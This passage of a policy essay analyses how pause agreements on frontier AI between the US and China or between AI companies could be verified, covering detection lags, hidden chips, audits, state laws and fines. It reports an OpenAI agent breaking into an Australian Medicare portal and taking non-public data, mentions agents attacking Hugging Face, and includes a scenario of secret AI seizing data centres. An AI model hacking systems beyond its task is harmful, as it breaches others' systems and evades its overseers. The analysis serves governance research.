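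Their model rules out an explosion driven by software alone, though, and Gan's pause begins just when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that the first systems able to automate AI development fully might create dramatically better ones within months, even without more chips. It says that fixed compute limits the number of experiments and that each new training run could take months, but that developers could plausibly work around both obstacles. Experience from 2019 to 2025 can't settle which side is right, because people still did most of the research then.

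An agreement could also restrict algorithmic research, but small experiments are the hardest violations to detect. Publishing the research instead, as under Plan A, would remove the need to detect it. But Forethought points out that a cheater could then adopt every published but forbidden technique at once. If enough of these techniques had accumulated, the cheater might make more progress in its first month of cheating than in any later month.

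### How much to rely on the dates

Gan's paper came out only in November 2026, and nobody seems to have published a detailed response to it yet. Its dates are much less certain than their decimal places suggest, because they depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration and on the assumption that every finding is true. The value of sole control over AI is again the most troublesome payoff. With everything else the same, lowering it from 4 to 3 delays the end of cooperation from month 18.9 to about month 30, and raising it to 8 brings the end forward to about month 11. Raising it to 16 gives a later date, about month 17, because governments with more at stake will also spend more on monitoring.

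The model also treats each review date separately. Governments that expected the agreement to end at month 18.9 might start preparing to race well before then, which could end it sooner. But the prospect of renewing an agreement many times could make both sides more willing to keep it. Gan acknowledges that the model leaves out repeated renewals, and that a pause might change how many chips countries buy.

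A more basic question is what the follower gains by overtaking. The dates use the lowest bar, counting the follower as successful once it passes the frozen frontier. If all that mattered was building the decisive system first, the shrinking window would not threaten the agreement, because the leader in Gan's example would build that system first even if it never reacted to the cheating.

If the follower instead needs a six-month lead, gaining it takes 28 months for a violation that starts on the first day and about 20 months for one that starts a year later. The window still shrinks, but it starts out much longer. It would reach 6.89 months at about month 40, after a 36-month pause had ended but well before the end of the five-year pause in Plan A.

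## Two proposed US-China agreements put to the test

Two proposed agreements between the United States and China are detailed enough to put through both tests: Plan A and a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who want to halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. Under both, governments would track down existing chips, follow new ones from the factory and monitor the data centres that use them. Both are designed to allow for the possibility that some chips may stay hidden. Plan A relies on the hidden chips being too small a share of the world's total for a cheater to win with them, while the draft treaty is meant to prevent anyone from running more than a handful of chips unmonitored.

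### Plan A's secret project

The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026 as the recommended path in a scenario called *AI 2040*. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence, but thinks they can slow it down until the world is ready. In the scenario, the two governments reach a deal in 2029 and have monitoring in place in 2030. They then raise a shared ceiling on AI capability, hold it at the level of top human experts from 2035, and allow superintelligence in 2040.

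Inspectors would trace chips through factory and customer records, and the owners would move them to licensed data centres that the other side could audit. The two governments could find about 98.5 per cent of existing chips this way, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote parts of the scenario. A secret project would be limited to the chips they missed.

In one branch of the scenario, China runs such a project on about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 per cent of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. The project builds AI that outperforms the top human experts in about 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044. A reader asked the AI Futures Project why this takes more than ten years, when countries racing openly would have needed only about one more year. The group replied that compute drives progress and that the Chinese project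 has very little of it.

A rough calculation supports that reply. In the open race, about half of the 200 million chips would be doing AI research, which is 200 times as many chips as the secret project has. Gan assumes that four times as many chips make research only twice as fast. On that assumption, the secret project would work at about a fourteenth (1/√200) of the open race's speed. It would need about 14 years to do what the open race does in one, so counting from 2030, it would finish around 2044.

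The number of hidden chips is much less certain than that match suggests. The group's 80 per cent range for the compute China could divert is 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute. The median is about 1.5 million chips, before allowing for later detection. The range assumes that both governments are competent, that China starts a year before the deal, and that the United States never gets unambiguous evidence. The last condition resembles the definition of D, because chips that American officials suspect but can't prove would still count as hidden.

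The AI Futures Project says only that a secret project of 500,000 chips would very likely be discovered, and it is less sure of this than of its other claims about secret projects. The next table instead uses the mean lag of seven years from the Soviet, Iranian and Syrian cases. It compares a response as fast as Alder's with one as slow as the American response to the Krasnoyarsk radar.

| Hidden chips | Share of world total | Time to superintelligence (A) | Timely discovery, three-month response | Timely discovery, six-year response |
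|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 22 years | 96% | 90% |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 14 years | 86% | 68% |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 8 years | 67% | 25% |
| 3 million | 1.5% | 6 years | 56% | None |

A project with 500,000 chips would finish in 2044, four years after everyone else had superintelligence, so discovering it would hardly matter. With 1.5 million chips, it would finish in about 2038, and the plan would depend on finding the project and acting quickly.

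These figures may be too pessimistic. Half a million H100-equivalents draw about 500 megawatts, so they should be easier to find than a reactor in the Syrian desert. Astral Codex Ten reports that even a project with 1.5 per cent of the world's chips would need more than a decade, so the group's full model must give the cheater a longer timeline than the square-root rule does. Chips also wear out, after about five years by one reader's estimate. At that rate, a 14-year project would need to replace its whole stock at least twice while inspectors tracked every new chip.

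### Research that the cheater can read

Plan A requires companies to publish their research, but not their models' weights. The reader who asked about the ten years also pointed out that a secret project could then use nearly every new algorithm. If published methods made its chips ten times as effective from the start, the square-root rule would cut the 14 years to about four and a half. In practice the improvements would arrive gradually, but the project could wait for others to fund the research.

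The AI Futures Project accepts that this is a problem and gives it as a main reason for letting legal AI advance through more chips rather than better algorithms, because algorithms spread to secret projects and chips don't. This is also its answer to Forethought, which would rather stop the growth in chips. The group adds that companies will spend less on algorithms if they have to give the results to their competitors.

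It is doubtful how well that would work. Another reader objected that a company could still profit from being first to use a new method. A podcast host reported that a member of the group had agreed that most of the slowing must come from regulation, not publication. A third reader doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than half. He imagined an Indian company releasing a model that seems slightly cleverer than it should, and an American agency spending months on emails while competitors copy the method. In his scenario, everyone is using the method by the time a president is willing to confront other leaders about it.

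This objection seems to me the most serious one to the group's estimate, because it doesn't require anyone to hide more chips.

 If he is right, A could be years shorter than the scenario assumes.

### What happens to a cheater under Plan A

If the deal breaks down, each side could destroy the chips that the other has added since the deal began. It could use remote kill switches or attack the other's data centres, which would be outside both countries, with the United States building in Mongolia and China in Canada. The threat is a version of MAIM. The destruction could be quick, but deciding to carry it out might take longer.

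Destroying the new chips would also leave the hidden ones intact. Under Plan A, the world's compute grows roughly 100-fold by 2033, so a secret stock of 500,000 chips would fall from 0.25 per cent of the total to about 0.0025 per cent. If the new chips were destroyed, the secret stock would return to its original share, and the secret project would regain much of its importance.

The group gives such a project less than a 10 per cent chance of victory. In Aarne and Petrie's inequality, with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, a country with a 10 per cent chance of winning would cheat only if it valued winning more than 11 times as much as continued cooperation. But the chance of winning used in the inequality must include every route to victory, including an open race after discovery. If China won 30 per cent of those races, its total chance would be up to 37 per cent, and cheating would be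 worthwhile once it valued winning about three times as much as cooperation.

Slowing everyone else down also makes cheating more attractive. In an open race, 500,000 chips would be almost useless, because somebody else would build superintelligence within about a year. Under the agreement, a cheater would have ten years to use the same chips. One participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion argued that fear of AI doesn't remove this temptation, because frightened governments would agree on a lower ceiling and each could still gain by secretly exceeding it. Another replied that countries sometimes keep their word out of honour. That may be true, but verification is still needed for cases where they don't.

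### The draft treaty's thresholds

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set much lower limits. Any group of connected or co-located chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. The limits on training are low enough that 16 chips take a while to reach them:

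| Limit | What happens above it | Time to reach it on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run on site | 7 days |
| 10^23 FLOP, for further training of an existing model | Forbidden | 73 days |
| 10^24 FLOP, for a new model | Forbidden | 2 years |

Scher and colleagues give the first and last times, and the middle one follows from them. All three assume efficient, low-precision training. The ban on further training is the weaker of the two prohibitions, because someone could break it in ten weeks with a cluster small enough to escape registration. The draft allows people to use powerful models whose weights are already public, so a violator could start from one of those.

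A breach of these limits is not yet a significant violation, and the gap between an illegal training run and a dangerous one gives the other parties time to respond. Training Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations, 500 times the limit for a new model, and would take 1,000 years on 16 H100s. At the same efficiency, a state with 10,000 hidden chips could break the limit in little more than a day but would need about 19 months to match Grok 4's training run.

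Better algorithms would close the gap. If they improve threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, 16 chips could do three years from now what 432 can do today, and inspectors would have to look for single chips to keep the same margin. The draft therefore bans research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so inspectors could interview them, keep track of where they work and place auditors in the riskiest organisations.

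They wrote the draft in 2025, when they thought existing models could not contribute much to building superintelligence. They warned that if AI could substantially automate its own development before the agreement began, inspectors would have to check what finished models were doing as well as what companies were training. Much of the 2026 debate concerns automated AI research, so an updated treaty would probably need those more invasive checks from the start.

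### Inspections and responses under the draft

Governments would have 120 days to move all large clusters into declared facilities and would update their registers at least every 90 days. Inspectors would monitor the chips continuously, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. Both D and L could therefore be short at a declared site.

Hidden sites are harder to police. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could locate the largest data centres within days or weeks and could probably find those with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They still set the treaty's limit at 16 chips, partly because an even lower limit would be harder to enforce. Below about 1,000 chips, the treaty would depend heavily on sales records and on people willing to report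 violations. It provides protected channels and rewards for those people.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) revised the 16-chip rule in April, because a violator could keep every cluster just under the limit. A cluster must now also be registered if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory attached to AI chips), which is the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and makes it need five times as many sites.

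The extra sites probably matter more than the extra cost, since a government that hoped to win control of superintelligence probably wouldn't give up because the price had doubled. If every site is equally likely to expose the operation, five times as many sites would cut the mean detection lag from ten months to two. MIRI expects such an operation to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and thinks it highly unlikely that all the technicians would keep quiet. The cost estimate is less certain, because it comes from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to scales nobody has tried.

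The United States and China could also demand inspections of suspicious sites, but under the draft, a council of the two countries would have to approve them by consensus. Taken alone, that rule would let a suspected country veto its own inspection. According to MIRI's later summary, either country could inspect on suspicion, and the treaty would need to make that explicit.

Once inspectors found a violation, the parties would try to settle the dispute, then turn to diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and finally disrupt the project by other means. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders who suspect a secret project might instead consider abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. Anyone who had signed because they feared extinction would find it hard to carry out a threat to do so, so deterrence would have to depend mostly on sanctions and sabotage.

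An open violation would be faster than a secret one, because the treaty leaves the declared data centres standing. A country that expelled the inspectors from a site of 1.5 million H100-equivalents could finish a run of 10^26 operations in two days. Scher and colleagues think rebuilding might take a decade or more if everyone had dismantled their chips and chip factories. Their treaty lets countries keep the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and it relies on inspectors and a willingness to enforce the rules to make up for the shorter warning.

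### A small share or small clusters

The two proposals disagree about what makes hidden chips dangerous. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. This is true of the time a secret project needs to build a given system, since 100,000 hidden chips work just as fast even if the rest of the world buys a billion more.

The share affects how much a successful violator gains. In Plan A, everyone else has AI at the level of top human experts, running on vastly more chips, so the AI Futures Project thinks 100,000 hidden chips would bring little strategic advantage. Under a long shutdown, the same chips might bring a large advantage. The group suggests that by 2040 a secret project could have made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient and be a few years from automating AI research, while everyone else had made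 no progress. It adds that the outcome of such a situation isn't obvious.

A reader who preferred to dismantle the chip supply chain was less afraid of secret projects. He put the chance that spies would find such a project at over 70 per cent, and expected governments that had destroyed their own chip factories to bomb it. He added that a violator in Plan A could use its secret AI to seize some of the huge legal data centres and take over an economy already full of robots. Without those data centres and robots, it would first have to build an army where everyone could see it.

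Both approaches depend on slowing algorithmic progress, the part of AI development that is hardest to monitor. Plan A can tolerate more hidden chips, but the research published under it makes those chips more useful. The draft treaty leaves a cheater less research to copy, but if its research ban fails, inspectors must be able to detect smaller numbers of hidden chips every year.

### Whether Beijing and Washington would accept the terms

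One critic in the AI Futures Project's discussion accepted that Plan A would be good for China but doubted that it would be good for Xi Jinping and his inner circle, who decide whether to sign. It would make ordinary citizens much richer while reducing the leadership's power. Another participant answered that the leaders' alternative is to lose the race to the United States, and they could then lose their power or their lives. That gives them a reason to sign but not necessarily to comply, because leaders with so much at stake might want a secret project as insurance.

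The terms that attract Beijing may put Washington off. Astral Codex Ten suggests that China would welcome an enforced tie because it is losing, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up the American lead. A sceptic of Plan A doubted that the two governments could arrange a pause in time, and thought that imposing one might end a politician's career because so much of the American economy depends on AI getting better. At Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules, which gives little reason to expect Washington to be more willing.

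A member of the AI Futures Project concedes that the plan probably won't happen, because it needs the American government to change course. He expects more political will as AI affects more people's lives. But the plan's favourable estimates assume that the deal begins about a year before AI can automate coding, and secret projects become much more worrying if the deal starts later than that.

The final table puts both proposals through the same steps.

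| | Plan A | Scher and colleagues' treaty, with the 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Significant violation | Stated: a secret project that reaches superintelligence and a decisive advantage | Stated: a forbidden step towards superintelligence, such as a run above 10^24 FLOP. Missing: the size at which a run becomes dangerous |
| Time to advantage (A) | Stated: more than a decade. Inferred: 6 to 22 years, depending on the hidden chips, and less if algorithms spread | Stated: 2 years to reach 10^24 FLOP on 16 H100s. Missing: the time from there to superintelligence |
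| Detection lag (D) | Stated: discovery very likely. Inferred: a mean of 7 years, from past violations | Stated: days or weeks for the largest data centres. Missing: the lag for small clusters and secret research |
| Response delay (L) | Inferred: quick destruction of legal chips after a possibly slow decision | Inferred: days at declared sites, months or years elsewhere |
| Payoff of cheating | Stated: under a 10% chance of victory. Missing: the value of winning compared with complying | Stated: nearly double the cost for a violator using small clusters. Missing: its chance of success and the value of winning |
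| Timely-detection test | Inferred: a 67% chance of passing with 1.5 million hidden chips and a three-month response | Missing: no result without A and D for a dangerous project |

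## Agreements between AI companies put to the test

Plan A and the draft treaty both need two governments to act first. Companies could start sooner, and some of their staff want them to. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* and commented that he would like laboratories to begin designing ways to coordinate even before the US government gets involved. Companies could agree to limit training runs, as in the agreement between Alder and Birch, or to adopt Amodei's pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to help build the next one.

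### How large a lead matters between companies

Leads between companies are short. In September, OpenAI led Anthropic by about seven weeks and xAI by about six months on Epoch AI's index. Suppose Alder and Birch therefore treat a three-month lead as significant.

If Birch uses its new model for research throughout a 90-day pause while Alder waits, Birch gains about three months of progress, so A is 90 days. Alder's quickest response is to end its own pause. If that takes two weeks, w is 76 days, and a 90 per cent chance of timely discovery requires a mean detection lag of 33 days. During a 60-day pause Birch could gain only two months, which would not be significant by itself. But the pause applies to every new model, so a second undetected breach would put Birch four months ahead.

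A lead in sales is easier to undo. Birch could sell a better model for seven months and take many of Alder's customers, but those customers could switch back once Alder had an equally good model. Fairly slow monitoring might therefore pass the timely-detection test, though it would still fail the deterrence test if Birch could keep the money it made in the meantime.

### What staff and governments can reveal

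AI researchers often change employers. Schulman co-founded OpenAI and worked at Anthropic before he joined Thinking Machines. Suppose 300 people know about a secret project, 10 per cent of them leave for a rival each year, and one in ten of those tells the new employer. That gives a detection rate of 0.25 a month, or a mean lag of four months before the rival finds out. States occasionally learn secrets from defectors such as Pasechnik, but weapons scientists change sides far less often than AI researchers change employers. People who leave also take methods with them, which shrinks Birch's head start even if nobody mentions the breach.

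The law protects only some of these people. California and Illinois forbid AI developers from punishing certain employees for telling the authorities or senior colleagues about a serious danger to the public or a breach of the state's AI law. These are the employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of safety incidents. An engineer who keeps a training cluster running might have to rely on older whistleblower laws. Neither state's AI law protects someone who hands documents to a competitor, as the former Birch engineer did.

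A government can also compel a company on its territory to produce records, which it cannot do to a foreign state. Alder spent weeks checking the engineer's documents, whereas investigators with a court order could compare them with Birch's computing logs. But they would need legal grounds to ask for the logs, and Birch's breach of a private promise to Alder might not provide any.

### What three state laws require

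California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier AI. Their strictest requirements apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The details below come from AGORA's copy of the California statute, *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

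| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that it happened | 72 hours after having reason to believe that it happened |
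| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty for each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |

None of these laws limits how large a model a company may train. Companies must report catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe materially more likely. Secret training runs are not on the list. The reporting deadlines start only when the company learns of an incident, so they shorten D only for incidents the company notices and reports. They would not have shortened D for Birch, which knew about its run from the first day and did not intend to report it.

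A company must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, but "deploy" means making the model available to outsiders. Birch could use a model internally for months without publishing anything. All three states require large developers to submit summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But the developer writes these summaries, and Alder would not see them because they are exempt from public-records requests.

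The laws would be more useful if companies wrote their agreement into the safety frameworks they must publish. Each state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework or for making false statements about following it. If Birch's framework included a 90-day pause as a precaution against catastrophic risk, secretly breaking the pause would apparently break the law too. Birch could drop the promise, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, so Alder might learn of the change a third of the way through a 90-day pause, or halfway through a 60-day one.

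### What an annual audit can catch

Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of these companies, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The developer hires and pays the auditor but cannot make the payment depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Since the audit covers the duties in the Illinois law, the auditor would check for a broken agreement only if the agreement was part of the developer's framework.

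Suppose it was, and that auditors always spotted a breach. Alder had nine months to discover Birch's training run. If Birch took the full 30 days to publish, the auditor would have to report within about eight months. With one audit a year and a run starting at a random time, the chance of that is about two-thirds. Alder had 76 days to discover a breach of the 90-day pause, so the auditor would have to report within the first 46, and the chance of that is 13 per cent.

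The developer arranges the audit, so Birch could start the day after one ended rather than at a random time. The next audit would then come too late in both cases.

A late audit can still deter cheating if the penalty is large enough, because logs and emails survive after a run ends. To hide a breach, Birch would have to falsify them or keep the project out of its records. Evaluators who work inside a company all year, as they now do at Anthropic, have a much better chance of noticing a breach while it is happening.

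### The Medicare breach

Information can travel slowly even when a company isn't trying to cheat. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. The incident did not violate a treaty, because OpenAI had not promised anyone to limit its development. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) describes unauthorised access by models during internal training and evaluation.

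The agent's task was to research medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of public models, and it hacked into a statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

| What happened | Date | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
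| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's security team sees the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The agency confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |
| The news has reached the prime minister's office | 19 September | 92 |

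OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach, even though it had all the records and, with no agreement in place, no violation to hide. It found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs. An outside inspector who relied on OpenAI to report breaches could not have learned of it sooner.

After that, OpenAI knew for at least 29 days without telling the agency. The prime minister complained that disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). A 72-hour deadline starting on 12 August would have brought the email forward by 26 days and California's 15-day deadline by 14, but neither would have shortened the first 54 days.

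Probably none of the three state laws would have required a report. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information, and nobody appears to have been hurt. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Even if a report had been required, it would have gone to American authorities, who might not have told Australia.

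The remaining delay was on the Australian side. OpenAI had written to an address for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. An agreement between companies could avoid this by naming the people who must receive reports and be ready to act on them.

If a breach of the 90-day pause were discovered at the same speed, Alder would confirm it on day 88 and have two days left for a response that takes two weeks. New rules take even longer. *Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Australia's government had backed 18 recommendations on AI safety by November but does not expect to introduce legislation until 2027.

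### How well companies keep voluntary promises

The companies had made voluntary promises before the White House Accord. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the Biden administration had obtained from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. On the commitment to protect model weights from theft, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

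The study relied on what companies had made public, so a company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it would have scored badly. The results therefore show how little a rival could have confirmed from outside, not that the companies broke their promises nearly half the time. A rival deciding whether to keep its own side of a bargain would have had to trust the other companies on much of what it couldn't confirm.

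### What a few months' head start is worth

Birch could profit from a secret model by selling it, using it for research or impressing investors with it. Selling it is the riskiest, because a model better than the agreement should allow would make Alder suspicious. Birch could reduce that risk by using the secret model to train a smaller one within the limit, then crediting the improvement to better data.

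Using the model internally draws less attention. Companies rarely publish when their staff started using a model, so there is little evidence on how long internal use lasts before release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so its staff could use it for about seven months before the public could. The gap is probably shorter now that companies release models more often. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were also unreleased, and IFP warns that automated research could widen the gap between the models companies use themselves and those they sell.

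Investors may offer the largest reward. If they valued Birch at $800 billion and the lead raised that by 2 per cent, its shareholders would gain $16 billion. Discovery would probably reverse the increase, but anyone who had already sold shares would keep the money. Cheating would be especially tempting before one of the record-breaking stock-market listings that Huamani and Chan mention.

### The fine that would make cheating unprofitable

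A worked example can show how large a fine would be needed to cancel the profit from sales alone. The figures are all assumed and don't describe a real company. Birch has revenues of $40 billion a year. Having the best model adds 10 per cent, or $4 billion, and half of that is profit, so the lead is worth $2 billion a year, or roughly $40 million a week.

Birch needs three months to turn its secret work into a product. Once Alder discovers the breach, three more months pass before Birch has to stop selling it. The two delays cancel out, so Birch profits for as many months as the breach stays secret. If Alder discovers it after seven months, Birch makes about $1.2 billion. If nobody ever finds out, Birch makes $2.08 billion in the year before its rivals catch up.

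Let G be the profit if Alder discovers the breach, H the profit if it never does, q the chance of discovery and F the fine. Cheating does not pay if

q × (G − F) + (1 − q) × H < 0

which means that the fine must be larger than

G + H × (1 − q) / q

| Time to discovery | Discovery certain | 80% chance | 50% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $0.5 billion | $1.0 billion | $2.6 billion | $8.8 billion |
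| 7 months | $1.2 billion | $1.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $9.5 billion |
| 12 months | $2.1 billion | $2.6 billion | $4.2 billion | $10.4 billion |

In this example, making discovery more likely helps more than making it faster. If Alder has a 50 per cent chance of discovering the breach after seven months, the fine has to be $3.3 billion. Discovery after three months would reduce the fine to $2.6 billion, and raising the chance to 80 per cent would reduce it to $1.7 billion. An annual audit that reliably uncovers old breaches could therefore be worth having even though it comes too late to stop them.

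The state penalties are far too small for this purpose. Birch would earn back a $1 million fine in about four hours. A court would have to find well over 500 separate violations to reach $1.7 billion under the New York or Illinois law. Earlier versions of the laws had higher penalties, but they were still too small. California's lawmakers cut the maximum to $1 million from $10 million, which Birch would have earned back in less than two days. New York's original limits were also ten times as high, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

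A fine tied to revenue comes closer to removing the profit from cheating. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models, or $1.2 billion for Birch. A fine of that size would roughly cancel the profit from a breach that Alder was certain to discover after seven months. But it would apply only if Birch's conduct broke European law as well as its promise to Alder.

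Discovery would also hurt Birch in other ways. If it lost contracts that would have brought in $1 billion in profit, the necessary fine would fall by the same amount, from $1.7 billion to $0.7 billion in the case with an 80 per cent chance of discovery. Customers might stay, though, if Birch still had the best model they could legally buy. Alder would also start racing again, which would matter to Birch if it had valued the truce, but not if it had joined only to avoid bad publicity.

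Fines would do little to deter a company that expected to win outright soon, as in Han and colleagues' model. According to IFP, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have said that AI research could be fully automated as early as 2028.

According to AIAIAI.FYI, Amodei has suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. Such an order stopped Birch's run in the original example, but the three state laws provide only fines for breaking a framework. If evaluators inside Birch discovered a breach of the pause after a month and the government halted the work two weeks later, Birch would be about six weeks ahead, slightly less than OpenAI's lead over Anthropic in September.
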